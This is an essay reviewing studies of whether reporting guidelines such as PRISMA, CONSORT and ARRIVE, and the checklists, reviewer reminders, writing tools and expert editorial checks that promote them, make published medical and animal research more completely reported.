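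Fewer of the later reviews appeared in endorsing journals, where the mean score was 34.5, compared with 31.7 elsewhere. This shift would have lowered the later average by only about 0.3 points, so it can't have masked a large effect.

Any effect of the extension should be clearest in its five new items. Reporting of all five improved, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but it had been improving slightly faster before the extension appeared. Reporting of four other items fell by 6 to 16 points: the effect measures the reviewers planned to use, the data from individual studies, the review's funding, and the funders' role. Veroniki and colleagues suggest that word limits and larger networks, which have more data to present, may explain some of these declines.

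The spread of protocols may explain part of the overall gain. The share of network meta-analyses with a protocol rose from 15% in 2013 to 39% in 2018, and those with a protocol scored about five points higher after adjustment for factors such as the journal's impact factor. When Veroniki and colleagues adjusted for protocols and these other factors, the difference between the periods shrank from 1.25 to 0.81 points. If PRISMA encouraged reviewers to write protocols, this adjustment removes part of its effect, but other campaigns for registration could also have led to more protocols.

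Smaller studies that don't measure a trend over time can show much larger gains. Veroniki and colleagues cite one in which the average number of PRISMA's 27 items reported in nursing reviews on Alzheimer's disease rose from 17.11 to 20.83 after 2009.

### Reviews from 2014 and 2020

*Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 300 reviews indexed in November 2020, a few months before PRISMA 2020 came out. All the reviews contained a meta-analysis of the effects of an intervention, nearly always a medical one.

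| What the review gives | Share of 300 reviews |
|---|---|
| Total number of records the search found | 100% |
| Effect estimate and its precision for each study | 96% |
| How the reviewers screened studies | 78% |
| Full search strategy for at least one database | 71% |
| How many people assessed risk of bias | 62% |
| A protocol or registration record | 42% |
| Full search strategy for every database | 27% |
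| At least one study excluded after full reading | 22% |
| Any data files, code or similar materials | 7% |
| Analysis code | 1% |

The items at the top and bottom of the table differ partly in how much work they require. Reviewers have the number of records as soon as they run the search, and they need it for the flow diagram. But nobody can write a protocol after the review is finished, and reviewers who didn't keep a tidy data file would have to make one. PRISMA 2009 also did not call for a statement on whether data and code were available. According to Nguyen and colleagues, nearly all the items reported by fewer than half of the reviews appeared only in the explanatory paper for PRISMA 2009, so authors who read only the checklist would have missed them.

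The team compared 294 of these reviews with 110 from February 2014. Three items clearly improved. A larger share of reviews reported a full search strategy for at least one database (72%, up from 55%), gave the total number of records (100%, up from 83%), and explained how the reviewers prepared the data (34%, up from 15%). Five other items were already above 90% in both years. Another six were all below 80%, and it was unclear whether they had changed.

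In the 2020 sample, 245 reviews cited a reporting guideline and 55 did not. None of the 27 items compared showed clear evidence of a difference, although seven were reported in more than 90% of reviews in both groups. To count as clear evidence, the whole confidence interval had to lie beyond a relative difference of 10%. By a rough calculation, an item reported in 60% of the reviews that cited no guideline would have had to appear in about 83% of those that did. The study gives no support for a benefit, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. As with STARD, several of the evaluators, including Page and Moher, had helped to develop PRISMA.

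The type of journal made a clearer difference than citing a guideline did. Fourteen of the reviews appeared in journals that specialise in evidence synthesis, eight of them from Cochrane, whose editors hold authors to strict reporting standards. These 14 did clearly better than the other reviews on half of the items compared. For example, 64% cited at least one excluded study, against 20% of the others. However, the sample is tiny, and such journals probably attract experienced teams.

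Journal policy also seems to affect data sharing. Authors shared some material in 18% of reviews where the journal required data sharing or a statement about it, and in 2% of the others. Part of this gap may come from Cochrane, which routinely publishes data files with its reviews. Eight of the 20 reviews that shared anything were in the specialist journals. Most reviews subject to a requirement still shared nothing, since authors could often comply by explaining why they had not.

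Readers can sometimes check a result without the data file. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, considered 175 of 296 reviews from the same month inherently reproducible because each contained a results chart from Review Manager, a widely used meta-analysis program. The team had to try to reproduce the results of the other 121.

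### Reviews that say they used PRISMA 2020

Authors were slow to adopt PRISMA 2020. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) examined 222 non-Cochrane reviews from January 2022 to February 2023, all of which reported following PRISMA. Only 67 cited the 2020 version, 86 cited the 2009 version (six cited both), and 75 did not specify a version.

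Because reviews were late to switch to PRISMA 2020, those that used it can be compared with those that did not. Suda, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review*, using reviews from 2021 to 2023 in emergency medicine journals. The 31 reviews that used PRISMA 2020 met 72.8% of its items, compared with 68.4% for the 100 other reviews, a difference of just under two items out of 41. The odds ratio was 1.24 (1.08 to 1.43), and the researchers concluded that PRISMA 2020 had significantly improved reporting.

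That conclusion is too strong. The calculation treats 5,304 judgements as if they were independent, although they come from only 131 reviews, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow. Of the 100 non-users, 78 had used PRISMA 2009, which means that the study mostly compares two versions of the guideline. Publication date may explain the rest. Non-users published up to March 2022 met 66.3% of items, but those published later met 72.3%, almost the same as the users. Suda and colleagues suggest that some of the later authors may have used PRISMA 2020 without mentioning it. (The users' score is also slightly too low. For the item on changes to the protocol, the main analysis leaves out non-users to whom it did not apply but counts 12 such users as failures. Treating both groups alike would give the users 73.5%.)

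Tsuge, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Use of GRADE, Protocol Registration, and Journal Impact Factor*, analysed 219 reviews from rehabilitation journals. The 107 that said they had used PRISMA 2020 reported 1.30 more items than the others (−0.06 to 2.65), or 0.45 more after adjustment (−0.54 to 1.45). Neither difference was significant. But the adjustment probably removes too much of the difference, because it controls for registration and the use of GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, and the PRISMA 2020 checklist itself asks for registration details and certainty ratings.

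The unadjusted gaps in the two studies are similar, at nearly two items and 1.3 items. Only the first gap is statistically significant, largely because Suda and colleagues counted items while Tsuge and colleagues counted reviews.

Including the 2020 sample, there are three comparisons here between reviews that cite a guideline and reviews that don't. Two found no clear gain, and the other found a small gain that nearly disappears among reviews of similar date. The list is not complete, and Nguyen and colleagues mention another study with the same negative result as theirs.

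Other recent studies give only levels of reporting, which depend heavily on the scoring rules. Ivaldi and colleagues scored 67 reviews, which met an average of 42.6% of PRISMA 2020 items (range 14% to 76%). *Reporting Quality of Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials*, on injury prevention in football, reports an average of 70.4%. Ivaldi and colleagues gave credit for an item only when a review contained every essential element of it in the expanded checklist. By that rule, 12% of the reviews they scored met the item on search strategies, compared with 52% of the emergency medicine reviews that used PRISMA 2020.

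### Careful authors and routine citations

Even a clear gap between users and non-users would not show that PRISMA caused it, because authors choose whether to use and cite the guideline. Suppose PRISMA has no effect, and half of all review teams are careful and report 80% of items, while the rest report 60%. If 70% of the careful teams and 40% of the others cite PRISMA, reviews that cite it will average 73% and reviews that don't will average 67%. This six-point gap is larger than the one in emergency medicine.

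A study of spin, which means presenting a treatment as more beneficial than the results show, suggests that this kind of selection is real. *Spin in Systematic Reviews of Rehabilitation Journals Was High Prevalence* found that, in a sample of rehabilitation reviews, the odds of spin in the main text were about a quarter as high in those that used PRISMA 2020 as in those that didn't (odds ratio 0.27, 0.13 to 0.57). No PRISMA item directly tells authors not to exaggerate, and PRISMA users in this field reported only about one extra item. Such a strong association is therefore probably due more to differences between authors than to the guideline, although the items on limitations could make some authors more cautious.

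The comparison can also understate a benefit, because some authors cite PRISMA without following it and others follow it without citing it. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) examined how 200 reviews described their use of PRISMA 2020. Of these, 20.5% clearly described it as a guide to reporting, 55.5% described some other use, typically as a guide to conducting the review, and 24% were unclear. Some review authors may have reported their reviews well but described their use of PRISMA badly. But PRISMA 2020 doesn't explain how to choose databases or assess risk of bias, so "we searched according to PRISMA" gives a reader no information about the search.

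Comparing the samples from 2014 and 2020 provides a rough check that doesn't depend on which authors chose to cite a guideline. The share of reviews citing one rose from 29% to 82%. If using a guideline made authors 20 points more likely to report a typical item, and citations tracked real use, this rise alone should have increased reporting of that item by about 11 points. Reporting of search strategies and data preparation improved by more than that, but most other items with room to improve showed no clear change. This argues against a large general benefit, but a small one remains possible because, with only 110 reviews from 2014, an 11-point rise could go undetected.

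A protocol or registration record is currently a better sign of complete reporting than a citation of PRISMA. In the rehabilitation sample, after adjustment, registered reviews reported 3.4 more items than unregistered ones, while reviews that declared use of PRISMA 2020 reported only 0.45 more than those that didn't. Some of the 3.4 is automatic because registration earns credit on the checklist, but only three items cover registration and protocols.

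## Experiments that ask authors or peer reviewers to use a checklist

Authors choose whether to cite PRISMA, editors choose whether to endorse CONSORT, and reporting may improve over the years regardless. An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning which manuscripts get a checklist. Both groups then come from the same journals in the same months, so any general improvement in reporting affects them equally, and careful authors should be about equally common in each.

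However, such an experiment tests only whether one way of promoting a guideline adds to what the guideline has already achieved. Authors in the control group can read ARRIVE or CONSORT too, and many have. If ARRIVE had already taught every animal researcher what to report, a trial of a checklist request would find no difference between the groups. According to *The present and future of peer review* (2025), the journals and manuscripts in such trials may also not be typical, and people may behave differently if they know they are in an experiment.

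Rejection could still bias the results, as it can in comparisons between journals, because researchers usually score only accepted manuscripts. The risk is smaller when the journal accepts similar shares of both groups, as it did in the main trials below.

### A checklist request at *PLOS ONE*

In 2015 *PLOS ONE* encouraged researchers to follow ARRIVE when reporting animal studies but didn't ask them for a checklist. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether asking would help. Their trial, IICARus, randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015. For half of them, the journal emailed the authors that the paper could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist and listed the page where they addressed each item. If they sent nothing, the journal asked once more and then let the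 paper proceed regardless. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

After early rejections, withdrawals and errors, 1,269 manuscripts remained. The journal accepted 672 of them, 332 with the checklist request and 340 without. (The 762 in the paper's abstract is a misprint.) Two trained assessors independently scored each accepted paper without knowing its group. They used 108 questions, most of which covered ARRIVE's 38 subitems.

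The main outcome was the share of papers that met all 38 subitems, and no paper in either group did, which was almost inevitable. If authors reported each subitem 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of papers would meet all 38 (0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.018). Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 1% to 10%, and to reach 10%, authors would have to report each subitem about 94% of the time. The median paper in the control group met 37% of the subitems. One subitem, on the animals' characteristics and health status, was reported in only one of the 672 papers, so the checklist could have greatly improved reporting of the other 37 without changing the main result.

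The results for individual items are more informative:

| What the paper reports | No request | Checklist request |
|---|---|---|
| Husbandry (food, water, light cycle, temperature and so on) | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| How the researchers decided on the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Whether they assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether the people assessing outcomes were blinded | 18.8% | 19.2% |
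| Which animals they excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Median share of all relevant subitems | 36.8% | 39.5% |

Husbandry was the only subitem to improve significantly, and it is one of the easiest to fix because any laboratory can look up its light cycle after the experiment. The statistical test for the other subitems was strict because Hair and colleagues corrected for making 38 comparisons. They had chosen a sample size to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in a single subitem. A rise from 3.5% to 7.5% would have been significant if it had been the only comparison, but with 38 comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

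Asking for a checklist probably improved reporting slightly more than the main result suggests. Papers in the checklist group reported 29 subitems more often than the control papers did, six less often and three equally often. The average gain works out at about 2.5 percentage points, or one extra subitem per paper, and a quarter of it came from better reporting of husbandry. Hair and colleagues did not test this average, but a gain of that size would be statistically significant in a sample this large if papers' scores had a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points.

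The 12-point gain in reporting random assignment is interesting because that item helps readers judge whether to believe a result. ARRIVE puts randomisation and blinding in the same subitem, so a paper that added only randomisation still failed, and the main analysis shows almost no change (8.3% to 10.5%). But the 12-point figure comes from an exploratory analysis of four items, and it was the largest of the four differences.

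The intervention failed even though most authors complied with it. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with a completed checklist, and excluding the other 31 made little difference to the result. Most authors evidently filled in the form without changing much in the text. The request also increased the median time papers spent in the editorial office from six days to nine. Hair and colleagues concluded that a "mandatory" checklist has little or no impact if nobody checks it. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) mentions pilot data with a similar result, in which authors who were told at submission which guideline to use did not improve their manuscripts.

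### What peer reviewers catch without a reminder

Peer reviewers might get authors to act on a checklist when they don't do so on their own. Reviewers already ask for some missing information, and readers can see how much in the BMC medical journals, which publish every version of a paper along with the reviewers' reports. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from these journals.

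| Item | Missing at submission | Added by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 43 of 93 | 22 (51%) |
| Sequence generation | 46 of 93 | 11 (24%) |
| Sample size calculation | 41 of 93 | 9 (22%) |
| Blinding | 57 of 93 | 11 (19%) |
| Allocation concealment | 59 of 93 | 9 (15%) |
| Important harms | 62 of 93 | 2 (3%) |

Registration is the only item in the table where authors filled about half the gaps. It takes one line, and anyone can see whether it is there. More than half of the published papers still didn't explain allocation concealment, and nearly two thirds didn't report harms. All the journals endorsed CONSORT, but reviewers mentioned it for only 20 of the 93 papers.

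Authors usually did what reviewers asked, though some gave the reviewer information that they left out of the paper. In six cases where a reviewer pointed out that there was no sample size calculation, the authors either did not respond or admitted in their reply that they hadn't done one, without saying so in the paper. Two other authors who were asked to justify their calculation deleted it. Some requests did harm, because in 15 papers authors added subgroup or sensitivity analyses that a reviewer wanted without telling readers they were unplanned. But in 27 papers, authors toned down their conclusions after reviewers objected that the results didn't support them.

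Other comparisons of early and final versions suggest that ordinary peer review adds about three to five percentage points to completeness. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, scored biology preprints, which authors post online before peer review, and the journal versions of the same papers. The share of applicable items reported was 4.7 percentage points higher in the journal versions (2.4 to 7.0). The assessors could recognise journal articles by their typesetting, which may have influenced their scores. In the imaging studies that Kazi and colleagues examined, the gain was 0.80 items out of 30, or 2.7 points.

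### Reminding reviewers what to look for

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes a small early trial that randomised 129 manuscripts at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. For half of them, the journal sent reviewers a reporting guideline and suggested others, such as CONSORT and STARD, as alternatives. Assessors rated each manuscript before and after review on a quality scale from 36 to 180. Suggesting a guideline added 0.9 points (−0.3 to 2.1), and even the upper limit is tiny on a scale of that length. The trial's other intervention, adding a statistician to the reviewers, added 5.5 points. But reviewers were free to ignore the suggested guidelines, and nobody recorded whether they used them. The scale also covers style and organisation, which a reporting guideline would hardly affect.

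*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger trials in which reviewers received much clearer instructions. CONSORT-PR covered reports of trial results at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*, and SPIRIT-PR covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. In each trial, the editorial office sent reviewers of half the manuscripts an extra email with a list of ten important, often poorly reported items and a brief explanation of each, and told them to ask the authors for anything missing.

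The protocol, *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), lists the ten CONSORT items: the primary outcome, sample size, sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding, the results for the primary outcome, harms, registration, access to the protocol, and funding. The email contained specific questions for reviewers, such as whether the paper made clear if care providers, patients and outcome assessors were each blinded. It also included a warning not to accept "double-blind" without further detail. A published paper got credit for an item only if it covered every applicable part.

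| | CONSORT-PR | SPIRIT-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts randomised | 510 | 244 |
| Published and scored | 243 | 178 |
| Items reported, with reminder | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Items reported, without reminder | 66.6% | 45.6% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Difference if each part counts separately | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 1.1 (−2.8 to 5.0) |

With ten items, ten points equal one item per paper, so both intervals exclude an average gain of one item, the smallest effect the researchers considered worthwhile. The CONSORT-PR interval also excludes the 11-point gain that the team used to plan the trial. That target was ambitious, at more than twice what ordinary peer review as a whole seems to add. Neither trial excludes a gain of half an item. A rough pooling of the two gives a gain of 1.7 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.6.

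Speich and colleagues concluded that reminding reviewers is not useful. I would put it less strongly, because an email costs a journal almost nothing and a gain of half an item per paper might justify it. However, reminders do take up the time of unpaid reviewers.

More than half of the items in SPIRIT-PR were inadequately reported, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain its result. The form of the reminder may have mattered, because a separate email is easier to overlook than a journal's standard instructions to reviewers. The team had wanted to put the ten items into those instructions, but the editorial software could not easily do this for only half of the manuscripts.

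### Where the effect was lost

The reports show whether the reviewers ignored the email. In *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) read the first-round reports on 533 of the manuscripts without knowing which reviewers had received the reminder. They had no access to the reports from the two PLOS journals. For each manuscript, they counted how many of the ten items at least one reviewer had asked the authors to clarify.

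The reminder did change what reviewers wrote. They asked about 21.1% of the items with the reminder and 13.1% without it, a difference of 8.0 percentage points (4.9 to 11.1). At least one reviewer mentioned a reporting guideline for 47% of manuscripts in the reminder group and 24% in the control group.

Ramirez and colleagues found that this difference fell to 4.2 points when they counted only requests about manuscripts that the journal went on to publish, and to 2.6 when they also required the published paper to report the requested item adequately. They attribute the drop to rejected manuscripts and to authors who did not make the changes.

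Rejection explains less than these figures suggest. Both the 4.2 and the 2.6 are shares of the items in all submitted manuscripts, including the 43% that were not published. Requests about unpublished manuscripts drop out of the count, but their items stay in the denominator, so the difference would have roughly halved even if reviewers had treated every manuscript alike. For readers of the journal, the relevant denominator is the items in published papers:

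| | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manuscripts: reviewers asked about the item | 560 of 2,650 (21.1%) | 352 of 2,680 (13.1%) | 8.0 points |
| Published papers: reviewers asked about the item | 308 of 1,500 (20.5%) | 197 of 1,520 (13.0%) | 7.6 points |
| Published papers: reviewers asked, and the final report was adequate | 173 of 1,500 (11.5%) | 105 of 1,520 (6.9%) | 4.6 points |

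Almost all of the difference in requests therefore remained among published papers. The drop came at the next step, where only about 55% of the items that reviewers asked about were adequate in the published paper, with or without the reminder. Some authors may have made only part of the change, such as adding the statistical power but not the expected outcome in each group, which would still have failed the item on sample size. Others could not comply because they had never done what the reviewer asked about.

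The remaining 4.6 points probably overestimate the reminder's effect, because reviewers sometimes ask for clarification of an item that is already adequate, and authors may add some information without being asked. But a gain of 4.6 points lies within the confidence intervals of both trials, so it is quite possible that the reminder made published papers slightly more complete and that the trials were too small to detect it.

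Reviewers overlooked most of the gaps even with the list in front of them, which limited the reminder's effect more than any later step did. In SPIRIT-PR, 54% of the items in the reminder group were still inadequately reported at publication, while reviewers had asked about only 21%. Reviewers who got the reminder raised an average of 0.9 of the ten items each, compared with 0.56 for those who didn't. For 14% of the manuscripts in the reminder group, a reviewer said that all the items were adequately reported, which was probably wrong in some cases.

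If reviewers had asked about every inadequate item in SPIRIT-PR, and authors had fixed 55% of them as they did here, completeness would have risen by about 30 points. This estimate is optimistic, since reviewers probably raise the easiest points first, but it suggests that journals would gain more by finding the gaps than by pressing authors harder about the few that reviewers notice. Speich and colleagues point out that reviewers are busy and that journals choose them for their knowledge of the subject, so they may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. They recommend that journals pay specialists to check for gaps. Hopewell and colleagues suggest a trained editorial assistant, and in their study, checking a trial report against the CONSORT items took 15 to 20 minutes.

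## Experiments with writing tools and editorial checking

Simple requests and reminders barely changed the published papers. Other approaches take more effort, such as giving authors a tool that prompts them while they write, or having someone check the manuscript and tell them exactly what to add. Blanco, Altman and colleagues (2019), in *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, searched the literature up to March 2017 and found 31 ways of getting authors to follow guidelines, from university courses to checks after publication. Researchers had evaluated only 11 of them, and by the reviewers' count just four of the evaluations were randomised trials. One of the four, a trial of a writing tool, showed a statistically significant benefit.

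### Two writing tools

*Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested COBWEB, a website based on CONSORT, on 41 master's and doctoral students, few of whom had ever written about a trial. Each student received the protocol of a real trial from a leading journal and had four hours to write six parts of the methods section. For three parts, chosen at random, the website showed the relevant CONSORT item, a list of details to include and an example of good reporting. For the other three, students got an empty text box.

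Two assessors, who did not know where students had used the tool, looked for details that the researchers had listed in advance for each protocol. They scored each part from 0 to 10. The average score was 7.1 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 points (1.5 to 2.7).

| Part of the methods section | Gain with the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trial design | 5.4 (4.1 to 6.7) |
| Randomisation | 3.8 (1.1 to 4.4) |
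| Participants | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) |
| Treatments | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| Blinding | 0.7 (−0.7 to 2.0) |
| Outcomes | −0.3 (−2.0 to 1.3) |

The 3.8 is probably a misprint for 2.8, which would lie in the middle of its interval and make the six gains average 2.1. Trial design accounts for more than 40% of the total gain. It includes whether the methods changed after the trial began, which a novice may not think to mention without a prompt.

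The parts that students wrote with the tool in an afternoon also scored 1.73 points higher than the published articles on the same trials. However, the assessors knew which texts were published, and nobody measured how readable the students' versions were. The main comparison also favours the tool, because students without it had no checklist and the scoring gave points for the kind of detail that the tool listed.

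WebCONSORT was a simpler tool, tested with real authors. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. When authors revised a trial report, the journal sent them to a website. Half of them described their trial there and got a flow diagram and a single checklist combining CONSORT with the relevant extensions. The other half got only the flow diagram.

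The analysis covered 197 revised manuscripts. Those in the WebCONSORT group reported 51% of the selected items, compared with 47% in the control group, a difference of 4 points (−2 to 10). The interval excludes the 15-point gain the researchers had planned for. About half the items were missing, so authors had plenty of room to improve.

Almost a quarter of the authors picked a wrong extension or overlooked one that applied, so some of them worked from the wrong checklist. These mistakes probably explain little of the result. The difference was 5 points when the researchers left out the wrongly chosen extensions, and 3 points among manuscripts whose authors had selected no extension.

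The content of the tools is a better explanation. COBWEB broke each item into specific details and gave examples, while WebCONSORT only listed the items. COBWEB users were also writing a first draft under supervision, with nothing else to do. WebCONSORT users had a finished manuscript, other reviewers' comments to answer and no sign that anyone would check the list.

Struthers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of timing from that of the artificial setting. They recruited 130 authors who were starting to write up a real study and gave half of them a template with the guideline's items, explanations and examples built in. The others got general advice and a recommendation of the right guideline. The template group reported 57% of items completely and the control group 50%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points (−4.6 to 18.4). The interval includes both no effect and an effect almost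 as large as COBWEB's, so early timing may still matter.

The trial is more informative about motivation. The team offered every participant a free expert check of the manuscript and sent reminders every six to eight weeks, but 89 of the 130 never submitted a manuscript, though the pandemic may have contributed. Only 37 manuscripts were usable. A compulsory form may do better, since an optional template can't help authors who don't finish the exercise. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, requires investigators to enter their results in tables, and Blanco and colleagues' scoping review cites evidence that some of these entries, especially on harms, are more complete than the journal articles.

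### An expert who checks the manuscript

*BMJ Open* already required a CONSORT checklist with every trial report. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested whether reports became more complete when someone also checked the manuscripts against it. They randomised 24 manuscripts that the journal had sent out for peer review. In 12 of them, David Blanco, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well, looked for eight core items, including sequence generation, allocation concealment and blinding. He then wrote a request for each gap. In one, he asked the authors to specify who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind, and gave a published example. The editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

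Two assessors, who did not know which manuscripts Blanco had checked, counted how many of the eight items each revised version reported adequately. The checked manuscripts averaged 7.01 items and the control manuscripts 5.68. After adjusting for the scores at submission, the difference was 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58), or about 18 percentage points. The lower limit is only 4 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

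The journal rejected three manuscripts from each group after peer review, so these had no revised version to score. The researchers gave each one a score of 8 minus its score at submission, on the grounds that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. This rule has strange consequences. A rejected manuscript that reported none of the eight items would get full marks, and one that reported all of them would get zero. The researchers therefore tried other assumptions too:

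| Treatment of the six rejected manuscripts | Adjusted difference in items (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 8 minus the score at submission (main analysis) | 1.43 (0.31 to 2.58) |
| Left out | 1.75 (0.80 to 2.75) |
| Full marks in the checked group, no change in the control group | 2.62 (1.49 to 3.65) |
| No change in the checked group, full marks in the control group | 0.03 (−1.45 to 1.63) |

The last row is very pessimistic, since the only revised control manuscript with full marks already had them at submission. It is more natural to assume that all six would have stayed as they were. The published figures then give an average gain of 1.83 items in the checked group and 0.33 in the control group, a difference of 1.5, so the odd rule evidently did not create the effect.

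Among the 18 manuscripts that authors revised, those in the checked group lacked an average of 2.99 of the eight items at submission, and authors filled about 82% of these gaps. Six of these nine manuscripts reached the full score. Authors in the control group filled about 17% of the gaps after ordinary peer review, which is close to what Hopewell and colleagues found for most items in the BMC journals. In the reminder trials, only about 55% of the items that reviewers raised were adequately reported at publication. Blanco's requests may have worked better because they specified the missing detail and included an example of a good sentence.

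The trial tested only one checker at one journal, and he knew which eight items the assessors would score. The researchers decided to adjust for the scores at submission after they had written the protocol, though this made little difference (the unadjusted gap is 1.33). A larger trial with several checkers would be worth running.

### Extra reviews at *Medicina Clínica*

The Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* had tested similar ideas earlier. In the 2007 trial by Cobo and colleagues, suggesting a guideline to reviewers had almost no effect, but adding a statistical reviewer clearly improved manuscripts. Statistical methods, clarity of reporting and study design improved most, by 0.4 to 0.5 points each on a five-point scale. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combines this trial with an older one from the same journal and estimates the benefit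 of a statistical reviewer at 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). But statisticians can also ask for different analyses, so the score reflects more than fuller reporting.

The next trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011), was closer to Blanco's. It randomised 92 papers that had passed ordinary peer review. A senior statistician checked 51 of them against the relevant guideline and wrote an additional review asking for whatever was missing. Most of the papers were observational studies, so the guideline was usually STROBE.

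Raters who did not know which papers had been assigned to the extra review scored each paper's overall quality from 1 to 5. The extra review raised quality by 0.25 points (−0.05 to 0.54), less than the 0.40 the team had hoped for. Four control papers received the extra review by mistake, and the estimated gain is 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63) when papers are grouped by the reviews they actually received. Quality improved in 43% of the papers assigned to the extra review and 20% of the others. The review probably helped, but less than at *BMJ Open*.

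The number of requests may be one reason. The statistician made an average of 13.5 requests per paper, and authors followed them less closely than they followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions. Blanco checked only eight items, and manuscripts in his group lacked fewer than four on average. A single rating of overall quality could also miss several added details that a count of items would capture.

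Cobo and colleagues point out that some requests also came too late, because authors who had ignored the guideline while planning their study could no longer satisfy it.

### Journals that make a checklist compulsory

From May 2013, the *Nature* journals required life-science authors to complete a checklist during revision. Authors had to state whether they had taken certain measures against bias and where the paper mentioned them. Those who had not taken a measure could comply by saying so.

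A team at the University of Edinburgh evaluated the policy in *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019). They compared 443 papers from Nature journals, submitted before or after the change, with 436 papers on similar topics from other publishers. The assessors worked from copies with the dates and journal names blacked out. The table covers the animal experiments.

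| What the paper reports | *Nature* journals, before | *Nature* journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about randomisation | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| The method of randomisation | 2% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Anything about blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| That someone was blinded | 4% | 23% | 1% | 4% |
| Anything about a sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
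| That the authors did one | 2% | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Excluded animals | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| All four topics | 0% | 16% | 1% | 1% |

The share of papers that addressed randomisation, blinding or sample size rose by nearly 60 percentage points in the *Nature* journals and by at most 6 points elsewhere, a gap that a general trend can't explain. The Cochrane reviewers of CONSORT had too little data to compare changes over time in this way between journals with and without a policy. Much of the rise came from authors stating that they had not taken the measure, which still saves readers from guessing. The policy had much less effect on reporting of laboratory experiments on cells and tissues, where only 3% of papers covered all four topics afterwards.

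The result is very different from the one at *PLOS ONE*, where a checklist request left the reporting of blinding in animal studies at 19%. *PLOS ONE* asked at submission and let papers proceed without a checklist. The *Nature* journals asked during revision, when authors were close to publishing in a prestigious journal and had good reason to do what the editors wanted. The Edinburgh team never saw the completed checklists, so it is unclear how strictly the editors compared them with the manuscripts. The policy also wasn't randomised, so some other change at the *Nature* journals could have contributed.

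*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* supports the finding with a smaller sample. It compares 80 animal studies published in 2013 and 2015 in *Nature* and *Cell*, which did not require a checklist. Reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*. Because the paper examines the same policy at one of the same journals, it doesn't show that the approach would work elsewhere.

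The *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics*, a dental journal, had the most demanding policy. An associate editor compared each trial report with CONSORT and kept asking the authors for changes until satisfied. Pandis and colleagues reported in 2014, as cited in Blanco and colleagues' scoping review, that every report fully covered 33 of the 37 items. No other policy described so far comes close. This was an observational study at a single specialist journal, but authors have little choice when an editor won't move a paper forward until it is complete.

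### What checking costs

Blanco and colleagues recorded an average of 87 minutes per manuscript for eight items, which works out to about an hour of expert time for each additional item reported. Badly reported manuscripts took no longer than well-reported ones. At *Medicina Clínica*, the statistician needed about 28 minutes to read a paper and 41 to write the review. Hopewell and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 20 minutes covers only finding the gaps, so explaining them to authors probably takes much of the time.

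The total time spent checking can be modest for a single journal. During Blanco's trial, *BMJ Open* sent 28 trial reports to reviewers in about five months. At that rate, checking every trial report sent to reviewers would take roughly 95 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks. Checking every CONSORT item, or every kind of study, would take far longer.

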